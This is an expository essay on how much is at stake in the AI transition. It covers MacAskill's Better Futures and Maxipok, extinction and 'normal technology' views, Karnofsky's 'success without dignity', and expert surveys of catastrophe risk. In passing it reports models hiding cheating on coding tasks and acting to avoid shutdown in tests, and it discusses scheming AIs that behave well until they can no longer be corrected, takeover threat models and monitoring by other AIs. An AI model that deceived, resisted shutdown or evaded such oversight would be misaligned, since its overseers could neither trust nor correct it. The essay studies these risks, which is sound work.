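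MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses much the same division to compare two kinds of work. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Suppose that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which is close to his own view. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points of value with 80% probability, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all risk of catastrophe.

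This compares the size of the two problems, not how easy it is to make progress on them. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to improve, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

His 10% is also an average, and very different distributions could produce it. If every surviving future were worth about 10% of the best, most outcomes would lie well away from both peaks and Dichotomy would be false. But the average would be the same if one surviving future in ten were close to perfect and the other nine close to worthless. Dichotomy would then be true, and many peaceful and prosperous futures would count as existential catastrophes.

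### Would decent societies converge on the best?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of what is possible would go on to achieve 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough while those further away escape, so that none stay in between.

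Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who holds all power. He might find out what is morally valuable and not care. If learning the truth about morality would change anyone's motives, he could also avoid learning it, to keep the motives he has. Competition between societies might push them all the same way, but a dictator with no rivals would not face that pressure. Other future people could probably understand such pressures and agree to resist them.

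The best argument for convergence is about how very rich people would spend their money. Suppose that each extra unit people spend on themselves brings less satisfaction than the last, while each unit they spend on doing good always brings the same amount. For example, if someone's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral aims, they will spend the first 100 units on themselves and the rest on moral aims. Moral aims would then get half of a budget of 200 units and 99.99% of a budget of a million. So if technology makes people rich enough, even those with only a weak wish to do good would devote almost all their money to it.

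MacAskill and Assadi reply that this shows which desires will get most of the resources, but not that those desires are good. Someone might want to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps, and never tire of it. Many people might each want to be the richest, and no amount of wealth could satisfy them all. People with sincere moral aims might be mistaken, and fill space with temples to their god.

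Past moral progress offers some hope, but less than it seems to. According to Brobin's (2026) *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think that people today mostly agree about things that are useful for many different ends. For example, two people may both want to help others, one because it makes them happy and the other because it is a duty. With enough technology, the first could produce happiness directly without helping anybody, and the two would no longer agree on what to do.

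The case for convergence is stronger for people who want to do whatever is right, whatever that turns out to be. One commenter on the paper pointed out that such people have a reason to pool their evidence and move towards each other's views. Somebody who simply wants to help chickens has no such reason to start helping cows. So how far societies converge may depend on how many powerful people want to do whatever is right, and nobody has good evidence about that.

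### Does value have an upper limit?

Dichotomy could also be true because a near-best future is easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, with no war, hardly any suffering among people or animals, and nature restored. They don't think any future could be so much better than this that a 0.1% chance of it would justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. This suggests that common-sense utopia has a large share of all the value there could be.

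The simplest theory of this kind adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling, such as tanh, which never exceeds 1. If common-sense utopia contains 3 units of wellbeing, its value is tanh(3), or about 0.995. A future with ten times as much wellbeing would be only about half a percent better. Nearly every large and happy civilisation would then be about as good as any other, and extinction would be the main thing to avoid.

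This supports Dichotomy only if the ceiling is low enough that most surviving civilisations get close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. If the world were already close, there would be little to gain from protecting the future.

If total value has a ceiling, the value of an action today also depends on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt or live on distant planets. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd. This dependence may also remove the ceiling's practical effect. If the universe already contains a vast amount of wellbeing, humans can change the total only a little, and if value rises smoothly with wellbeing, each extra unit within that small range adds almost the same value. Someone who believed in the ceiling would then weigh most choices much as if there were none.

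Their most serious reply is that badness seems to have no limit. They imagine a future in which all the solar system's resources are used to keep huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain. A future with ten times as many such beings would seem about ten times as bad. If so, bad futures could range from slightly worse than nothing to unimaginably terrible, and we would have no reason to expect them to cluster at any point.

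Suppose the value of the future has no lower limit but does have an upper limit, which a common-sense utopia nearly reaches. People could reach about 10²² star systems, so a universe full of misery could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of such a universe would then make human survival bad on average. A theory that seemed to support Maxipok might instead imply that promoting extinction is one of the best things to do.

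### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The remaining defence is that the best use of matter and energy may be so valuable that all other uses are worth almost nothing by comparison. This argument needs neither convergence nor a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi call the ideal product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule. On this view, future people either make valorium or achieve almost none of the value they could have.

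MacAskill and Assadi's threshold for this is that the best uses be, on average, more than a thousand times as valuable as the ordinary uses that do at least some good. They also argue that although almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, it doesn't follow that almost every likely one is. Almost no possible arrangements of metal are cars, for example, but General Motors still makes cars. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes the same point about aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them.

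The evidence on whether some human experiences are far more intense than others is thin and mixed. Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt around his seizures could be worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too, which would make extreme pleasures rarer. Both patterns could hold if pleasure rises slowly within each kind of experience while some kinds are far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but either may be far better than eating ice cream.

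People's preferences suggest that the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better than the best moments of their lives so far. Suppose someone could choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as those moments and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years of nothing much. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better, the gamble would have the higher expected value. MacAskill and Assadi think most people would prefer the guarantee, or at least be unsure. But humans may be bad judges of this. Natural selection favored terrible pain more strongly than great joy, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Differently designed minds might feel joys that humans cannot imagine.

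MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether the best uses are that much better, which seems right given this evidence. Their case against Dichotomy doesn't depend on the answer.

### Shared resources and uncertain values

Even if only valorium has much value, some people might make it while others don't. Groups with different values could divide up space, and if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first division might last. The value of the future would then depend on the share the valorium-makers controlled, which could be anywhere from none to all. Individuals might also devote only some of their own resources to valorium. Raising the valorium-makers' share from 20% to 21% would add one percent of the value of the best possible future, even if it prevented no catastrophe. The same reasoning applies if some societies converge on what is best and others do not.

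Another commenter objected that dividing space among many groups might bring back something like Dichotomy. Suppose that each group has an even chance of using its share perfectly or wasting it entirely, independently of the others. With four groups, the value of the whole future would typically vary by about 25 percentage points around an average of 50%. With 10,000 groups, it would vary by about half a point. Nearly every future with survivors would then be worth about the same, so the future's value would depend mainly on whether anyone survived to divide up space.

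This is a good objection, but it works only if the groups choose independently. If one company's AI advised all of them, or if they inherited the same laws about how to treat digital minds, they might all go wrong together. Improving that AI or those laws would then raise the average.

Trade could also make middling futures less common. Groups that want different things can each trade what they value little for what they value more, so a divided universe could be nearly as good by each group's standards as a united one. But Brobin notes that groups able to trade may also be able to make threats, such as to create something another group finds horrible unless that group gives way. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a major danger.

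MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody knows enough to be confident in Dichotomy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that all futures are worth either 0 or 1, and a 50% chance that their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This person should give a 40% probability to a value between 0.1 and 0.9. The more someone doubts Dichotomy, the more probability they should give to values in the middle.

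A defender could reply that the views on which Dichotomy is true deserve extra weight because more is at stake on those views. If valorium might be a thousand times better than anything else, perhaps that possibility should dominate even if it is unlikely. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to less plausible views on which the stakes are higher still. A 10% chance that valorium is 1,000 times better contributes 100 to the average. A 1% chance that it is 100,000 times better contributes 1,000, and a 0.1% chance that it is ten billion times better contributes ten million. The least plausible views end up determining the average, which may have no finite value. There is also no agreed way to compare how much is at stake under different moral theories.

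Doubt about Dichotomy does not show that middling futures are likely, because the likely futures might still fall into two clusters without anyone being able to tell. But people have to act on the probabilities they have, and those are spread across the range of outcomes.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*) thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Maxipok is true or false. He thinks people should treat it as a heuristic that will sometimes be wrong, and judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics. Bostrom had similarly called it "at best" a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi attacked a much stronger version of the rule, which only a very strong version of Dichotomy could support.

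Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker version more plausible. He suspects that most lock-ins that steer the world away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok already covers them. On this view, a world government that permanently reduces the future's value by 5% is possible but unusual. Permanent authoritarian control would more often eliminate nearly all of that value, and a person applying Maxipok properly would oppose it.

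He also wanted more than an example in which the rule fails. MacAskill and Assadi suggest other aims, including a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and preventing any single country or company from controlling advanced AI. But they don't show that people who pursued these aims would do better than people who followed Maxipok. The complaint is fair, because the world government example assumes somebody already knows that the loss is 5%. A real government would have to guess, and a wrong guess could lead it to accept a risk of extinction to protect diversity that would have survived anyway.

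People may also find it easier to cooperate on avoiding catastrophe. As another commenter noted, America, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, had the more basic worry that Maxipok is useful only to somebody who knows how to reduce existential risk, and people don't even know whether slowing AI down would do so. The alternatives to Maxipok have the same problem.

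Someone can also accept that futures fall into roughly two clusters and still want more than Maxipok. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Beyond Maxipok* that reaching a great future takes a long series of correct decisions, which nobody could make by luck. So nearly all great futures must contain some process that reliably makes good decisions, and such a process would probably get almost everything right. He expects great futures to be about equally good and much better than the rest. He gives a little probability to futures in between, mostly ones where different groups divide up space.

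A world that avoids disaster for the next few centuries might still fail to develop such a process. For example, a thoughtful dictator could take control, reflect for a long time, and miss what is valuable. Cotton-Barratt therefore adds another aim, which he calls good reflective governance. This means getting the world into a state where it can reflect well enough to find its way to something great. He warns against choosing a particular form of it now, because nobody yet knows what it would require.

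MacAskill disagrees with Cotton-Barratt about Dichotomy but recommends aiming for something very similar. He thinks the priority should be "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In such a state, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

### Futures worse than nothing

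Much of this argument uses a scale from zero to the best possible future, but some futures could be worse than zero. Moorhouse explained on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill left out futures worse than zero to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures were very unlikely or unimportant.

Leaving out futures worse than extinction matters for Maxipok because the rule treats all existential catastrophes alike. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a typical good future 1, and a future full of misery −10. With a 99% chance of the good future and a 1% chance of misery, the expected value is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. A policy that removed the risk of misery but created a 2% risk of extinction would raise the expected value to 0.98. Someone following Maxipok would still reject the policy, because it doubles the chance of an existential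 catastrophe.

The formula from *Beyond Existential Risk* also needs an extra term if an action can change how bad a catastrophe is. In this example, making the miserable future half as bad would be worth 0.05, compared with 0.01 for removing a 1% risk of extinction from an otherwise good future.

How likely a future is to be worse than nothing depends partly on ethics. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count four to ten times as much as happiness. At ten times, a future is bad overall if it contains more than a tenth as much suffering as happiness. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points to a stricter view that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. On that view, a huge and mostly joyful civilisation could be worse than an empty universe if even a small minority of its members lived in agony.

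One commenter thought vast numbers of miserable lives were unlikely, since beings who preferred death could choose it. But farmed animals can't make that choice today, and digital minds might not be able to either. MacAskill suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing terrible ones, though he is far from certain. Cotton-Barratt also gives hellish futures a small probability, but thinks making them less likely is especially important.

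### The ends of a range

The stakes are very high even without Dichotomy. If every future were worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability, two futures picked at random would differ on average by half the value of the best one. If futures were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average difference would fall to a third, which is still enormous. It would be larger if some futures were worse than nothing.

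But "very good" and "very bad" are then the ends of a range, and many outcomes would fall between them. Where a future falls also depends on one's moral view. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls a view "easygoing" if many different futures count as close to the best under it, and "fussy" otherwise. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most plausible views are fussy. If value were proportional to the number of happy people, a common-sense utopia confined to one star system might achieve only about one part in 10²² of the value people could achieve by settling all the others. It would be almost worthless by that standard, though nearly everyone alive today would call it a triumph and, as Moorhouse points out, its joy and freedom would be real.

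So a "very bad" outcome of the AI transition may mean that billions of people would die, or only that humanity's descendants would miss most of what they could have had. Preventing the first doesn't guarantee avoiding the second, and as the world government example shows, an action can make one less likely and the other more likely.

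## Would the outcome be much the same whatever people do?

The case for high stakes depends on the outcome still being open, which many well-informed people deny. Some expect superintelligence to kill everyone, no matter how careful its builders are. Some expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope. Others expect things to go well because alignment will be easy, or because companies will fix whatever goes wrong. If the probability of a good future is stuck near 0% or 100%, then d, the amount an action changes that probability, is tiny. People would then have little reason to worry about how AI arrives, even if the gap between the good and bad futures were enormous.

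### Extinction whoever builds it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). They expect loss of control by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

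They start from the fact that nobody designs an AI system's goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that the book treats this process as closer to alchemy than to science. The system may end up with goals that produce good behaviour in training but different behaviour once it has more options. People, for example, evolved a taste for sugar because it provided energy, then invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and it would win any fight over those resources. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods then have to work the first time on a system that could.

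Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the stakes are high but deny that careful development changes the result. They argue that everyone would die whether the AI was built by a careful company or a reckless one, a democracy or a dictatorship. They think people can still prevent this by refusing to build it, and they want strict monitoring of chips to make sure nobody does. On their view, d is close to zero for most of what AI companies call safety work and very large for a ban.

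Nobody can be nearly certain of extinction without being nearly certain of every step that leads to it. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, most AI safety advocates agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but whether that would lead to extinction is more controversial. Karnofsky doubts that AI would be inclined to take over, at least if its abilities are roughly human. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI can have goals its makers didn't intend and still not scheme to control everything, just as most people don't. He also thinks the comparison with evolution is less worrying than it looks. Natural selection favoured whatever worked over a human lifetime of about 80 years, with nobody correcting bad behaviour, yet people turned out only partly power-seeking. AI companies, he said, were mostly training their systems on short,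 narrow tasks, in which hoarding resources earns no reward.

The evidence Karnofsky had in July 2025 was mixed. Models cheated on coding tasks and disguised it, and some did strange things in tests to avoid being shut down. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", apparently after an attempt to make it less "woke". Karnofsky thought it was clear that companies couldn't make AI behave exactly as they wanted, but people looking for models that were trying to gain money or power had found very little. He finds the strongest reason to expect power-seeking is that companies will eventually reward AI for open-ended results, such as making money by any means. He expected tasks to lengthen to days but stay narrow. The best models now often finish software tasks of that length, so much of his reassurance depends on the tasks staying narrow.

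Good behaviour is also weak evidence that an AI is not scheming, because a scheming AI would behave well until people could no longer correct it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and that an honest model would always pass a test that a schemer would pass 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is scheming falls only to 47%. Ten such tests would bring it down to 26% if they were independent, but a schemer that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others.

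Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work on automating jobs, complain of this difficulty in the title of their paper *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The complaint is a good argument against near-certainty. If almost any behaviour is compatible with a coming takeover, nobody can have become sure of one by observing behaviour. But it doesn't show that the danger is small, since a well-behaved model is nearly as likely if the danger is large as if it is small.

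AI has moved through the range of human intelligence more slowly than popular explanations of superintelligence once suggested. Those explanations showed a scale running from birds to chimps to the least intelligent people to Einstein, with the last two so close together that AI would quickly pass both. Karnofsky considers that chart falsified. He estimated that AI passed the lower human mark around 2023, and said researchers had since had two and a half years to study systems clever enough to misbehave in interesting ways but not clever enough to get away with it. That gives developers more practice before the attempt that has to work, though AI could still move through the rest of the human range quickly.

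### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for moderate outcomes in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing a method is much faster than turning it into a dependable product, and that organisations take even longer to rearrange their work around the product. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Meanwhile, people discover the failures, and courts, regulators and insurers respond.

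Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the burst of progress in Karnofsky's second premise, and with it the idea that errors will come faster than people can correct them. In the model with three junctures, they would put *r*, the fraction of failures that people can repair, close to 1. If *r* were 0.95, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.99³, or about 97%, and handling any one juncture better would hardly change that. They don't claim this for every possible AI, and later in 2025 they agreed with members of the *AI 2027* team that AI that can do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

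Many experts are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to the heads of AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and other experts, alongside superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In spring 2026 the panel rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 and the same chance to the two higher levels combined, with 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update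 Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

The panel's experts expect moderate economic effects even if AI advances dramatically. In the panel's "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in this scenario, the median expert expects rich economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% lately. The median expert gives growth of 10% or more a one-in-ten chance, whereas Karnofsky asks what 100% a year would be like. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will come. Karnofsky disagrees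 with Narayanan and Kapoor about the same question, and faster progress in AI won't settle it by itself.

But the panel has probably underestimated that progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that some model would succeed 80% of the time on 3.4-hour tasks by the end of the year, and on eight-hour tasks by 2030. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

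Slow adoption also offers less protection than it seems. Only a few companies need to adopt an AI that speeds up AI research, and they are the most eager to do so. A modest growth rate doesn't rule out disaster either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the same experts who expect 5% growth after rapid progress give a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

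Governments may react faster than people expect, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In that survey, which closed on June 10, the median expert gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later the American government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. This was a quick response by an ordinary institution, but the models had already been released and were in use, so it didn't count for the forecast.

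### Easy alignment and self-correcting markets

Some optimists accept that AI will be enormously powerful but don't think alignment will be hard. A good version of their case appears in the comments on Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023). The argument is that people often write about what they want and what they think is right, so a model learns about human values by learning to predict text. Carrying out a long plan in a messy world is much harder to learn, so by the time an AI could take over, it would have understood for years what people care about. One commenter suggested that aliens who already knew Earth's biochemistry could learn to keep humans alive in a zoo from a single textbook, or even one long chapter.

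The same commenter pointed out that the aliens also have to want the humans to live. A model trained on human writing absorbs people's ambition and competitiveness along with their kindness. Human autocrats share most human values, yet their record is not encouraging. The Grok episode may illustrate this worry. On one theory, the model had learned what both a sensible person and a raving antisemite sound like, and training that pushed it away from the first moved it towards the second. If so, the failure didn't come from a lack of knowledge about human values. Karnofsky thinks that sort of failure ought to be fixable, though he isn't confident.

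Other optimists rely on markets. Customers don't want software that cheats, so companies have a reason to fix it. Karnofsky would agree about almost any other technology. When air pollution rose, for example, people noticed that they disliked it and passed laws, and it fell. He guesses that most people who are terrified of overregulating AI think of it as the next internet, and if he believed that, he would also want to release it and deal with problems later. He thinks AI is different because it could put the world into several unfamiliar situations very quickly.

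Markets are also bad at fixing faults that customers can't see. Customers will complain about a model that botches a spreadsheet, but not about one that reliably hides its intentions. And the people who suffer from a fault may not be the ones who can fix it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late 2025 survey that asked 272 experts who was most exposed to 24 risks from AI and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The experts considered users and the general public the most exposed, and developers and governments the most responsible. Companies therefore have a weaker incentive to prevent these harms than the people who would suffer them.

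### Success without dignity

Yudkowsky once suggested that humanity was doomed but could at least aim for "death with dignity" by putting up a good fight. In "Success without dignity", Karnofsky replies that humanity might put up a terrible fight and win anyway.

In 2023 Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the groups working on the problem barely grew and discovered nothing surprising. The best hope in such a world is a period in which AI is about as capable as people. Systems at that level might have some bad motives and still do useful work, as many employees do, because rebellion would look hopeless. Karnofsky imagined being an AI watched by three other AIs while somebody probed his brain, and concluded he would give up on taking over the world. Developers could use fairly crude methods, such as training some AI systems to argue that others are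 dangerous, or searching hard for inputs that make a system misbehave.

A few months of this could be enough, because huge numbers of AI workers running at high speed could do millions of person-years of research. Some could work on alignment. Others could document the risks well enough to convince governments, or invent ways for rivals to check that neither is building something unsafe. Karnofsky therefore doesn't treat alignment, power grabs and rivalry as separate problems that people must solve one after another, since solving alignment well enough would help a great deal with the other two.

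Not every company has to be careful, either. If careful companies' systems control 90% of the resources and reckless companies' systems control 10%, Karnofsky expects the careful side to win, much as the police usually contain criminals who ignore rules that the police have to follow. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, thought the most reckless company might decide the outcome, for example if it had the best model or if a small group could use AI to build a biological weapon. Karnofsky accepted that these things could happen but didn't see why anyone should expect them.

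Historical examples make a lucky escape seem less strange. Karnofsky thinks most of the policy response to COVID-19 was useless or worse, but vaccines arrived quickly. Cheap solar power may limit climate change despite feeble policies. He says most successful human ventures look like dumpster fires up close, and a bednet with holes can still prevent malaria. These examples are subject to an obvious selection effect, because civilisations that failed to muddle through are no longer around to provide counterexamples. One reader objected that people have rarely controlled the consequences of their inventions. For the future to go well, humanity would have to manage its affairs radically better, and the reader found it far-fetched to expect that from luck.

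By early 2025 Karnofsky saw "less dignity" but "more hope", as he put it in a document he circulated privately. In 2023 famous researchers and company heads had publicly warned of extinction from AI, and Britain had held an international summit. Since then, opponents had defeated fairly modest attempts at regulation, and some American politicians had tried to stop states from regulating AI while putting no federal rules in place. His hope came from the technical side, especially the long period of roughly human-level AI and the short tasks companies were using in training.

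That July he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of the interview, he put the odds of success at roughly even despite continued recklessness. In the conversation itself he sounded slightly more hopeful, and said "we'll probably get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job". The 2023 figure was a minimum and concerned only AI takeover, so the later odds don't amount to a fivefold rise.

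It may seem that if luck can save a reckless world, there is less reason to be careful. Karnofsky draws the opposite conclusion. He pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. In the usual version,

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where *x* measures everything that favours success, including luck. If *p* is 50%, raising *x* by half a unit brings it to 62%. If *p* is 1%, the same effort brings it to only 1.6%, and if it is 99%, to 99.4%. Somebody who thinks humanity is doomed without near-perfect conduct puts the world on the flat part at the bottom, where small improvements achieve almost nothing. Karnofsky thinks there is enough luck in the situation to lift the world onto the steep part, where moderate skill can make up for moderate bad luck.

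But the curve is equally steep going down, so a mistake that lowers *x* by half a unit would reduce the chance of success from 50% to 38%. Both helpful and harmful actions therefore matter more when the odds are even, but it is no easier to tell them apart.

### What the surveys asked

Karnofsky's odds are one man's guess, and he works for an AI company. The people in the informal 2021 survey he cited had chosen to work on AI risk, so they were presumably more worried than most. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a much larger survey from October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents divided 100% between five possible long-run outcomes of having machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction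 as the example of the worst.

Of those researchers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The exact numbers are less reliable. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The researchers also gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2047, but that it could do all occupations only by 2116. The 2017 survey also had a gap of decades between the two dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of framing effect among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with unrepresentative samples and the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. It suggests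 that questioning the same people repeatedly, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does, may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

In May, June and July 2026 the panel forecast both harms and benefits, first on the assumption that AI progress is slow and then on the assumption that it is rapid. In the slow world AI is only a capable assistant. The median expert's answers were:

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
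|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 2% | 10% |
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Faster progress makes both the good and the bad forecasts more extreme, as one would expect if powerful AI raises the stakes. But the forecasters expected average life satisfaction, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, to be only about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040 in most of the scenarios. They also thought rapid AI could damage political systems. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

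The median expert's 10% chance of catastrophe is well below what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but still well above what most people would accept from any other technology. Each row of the table has its own median, so the expert in the middle on catastrophe may not be the one in the middle on life expectancy, and the table can't show that any one person thinks both very good and very bad outcomes are possible. The 2023 survey can show this because each researcher had to divide one set of probabilities between good and bad outcomes.

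### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

An average estimate of 50% can come from very different opinions. Everyone in a group might think there is a 50% chance of a good outcome, or half might say 5% and the other half 95%. In the second case, all the members think the outcome is nearly settled, but they disagree about whether it will be good.

A standard way to measure this is to split the total variance into a part from each person's uncertainty and a part from disagreement between people. For a yes-or-no event, a forecast of *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). In the first group, every forecast has a variance of 0.25 and there is no disagreement, so the total is 0.25. In the second, each forecast has a variance of only 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, but is 0.45 from the group's average, so disagreement adds 0.45², or 0.2025. The total is again 0.25, but 81% of it comes from disagreement.

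Across all the questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's early surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that experts' individual uncertainty and the disagreement between them each accounted for roughly half the variation in forecasts. For a yes-or-no question with an average of 50%, that would be like half the experts saying 15% and the other half 85%. Most of the questions were about things like the pace of progress, so the split may be different for questions about how the transition ends. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting uncertainty and disagreement separately. In one survey it uses as an example, the median expert thought there was a 20% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2048, but the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60%.

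Someone who can't tell which half of a divided group is right may reasonably put the odds at 50%, but it doesn't follow that people can change the result, because the uncertainty is about a fact that might already be fixed. Perhaps alignment is either so easy that success is 98% likely or so hard that it is 2% likely, and the two cases seem equally likely, which makes the overall chance 50%. The push that raised Karnofsky's even odds by 12 percentage points would then add only about one point on average, because the same push changes the odds much less when they are already close to 0% or 100%. Karnofsky's 50% supports his conclusion about effort only if much of his doubt is about events still to come, such as what companies do with their human-level AI, rather than about how hard alignment was all along.

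A more direct approach is to ask experts for two probabilities, one if people act and one if they don't. Saeri and colleagues did this for the five years to late 2030. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks they assessed. With what the researchers called pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, unemployment and inequality, and environmental harm.

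These experts evidently think that how people handle AI makes a real difference, but that sensible precautions would still leave plenty of danger. Their figures look high, though. They put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% under business as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, those answers imply only about a 16% chance by 2031, even though the institute's event requires far fewer deaths. Part of the gap may come from the survey's inclusion of harms to democracy, and part from its use of averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, while the institute reports medians. The survey also covered the effect of good precautions but not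 the chance that a well-meant precaution makes things worse.

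## Why can reducing one danger increase another?

A precaution can work as intended and still leave the world worse off, because the same measure that prevents one disaster may help cause another. People who worry about AI fear different disasters, so they often ask for opposite policies.

### The caution view and the competition view

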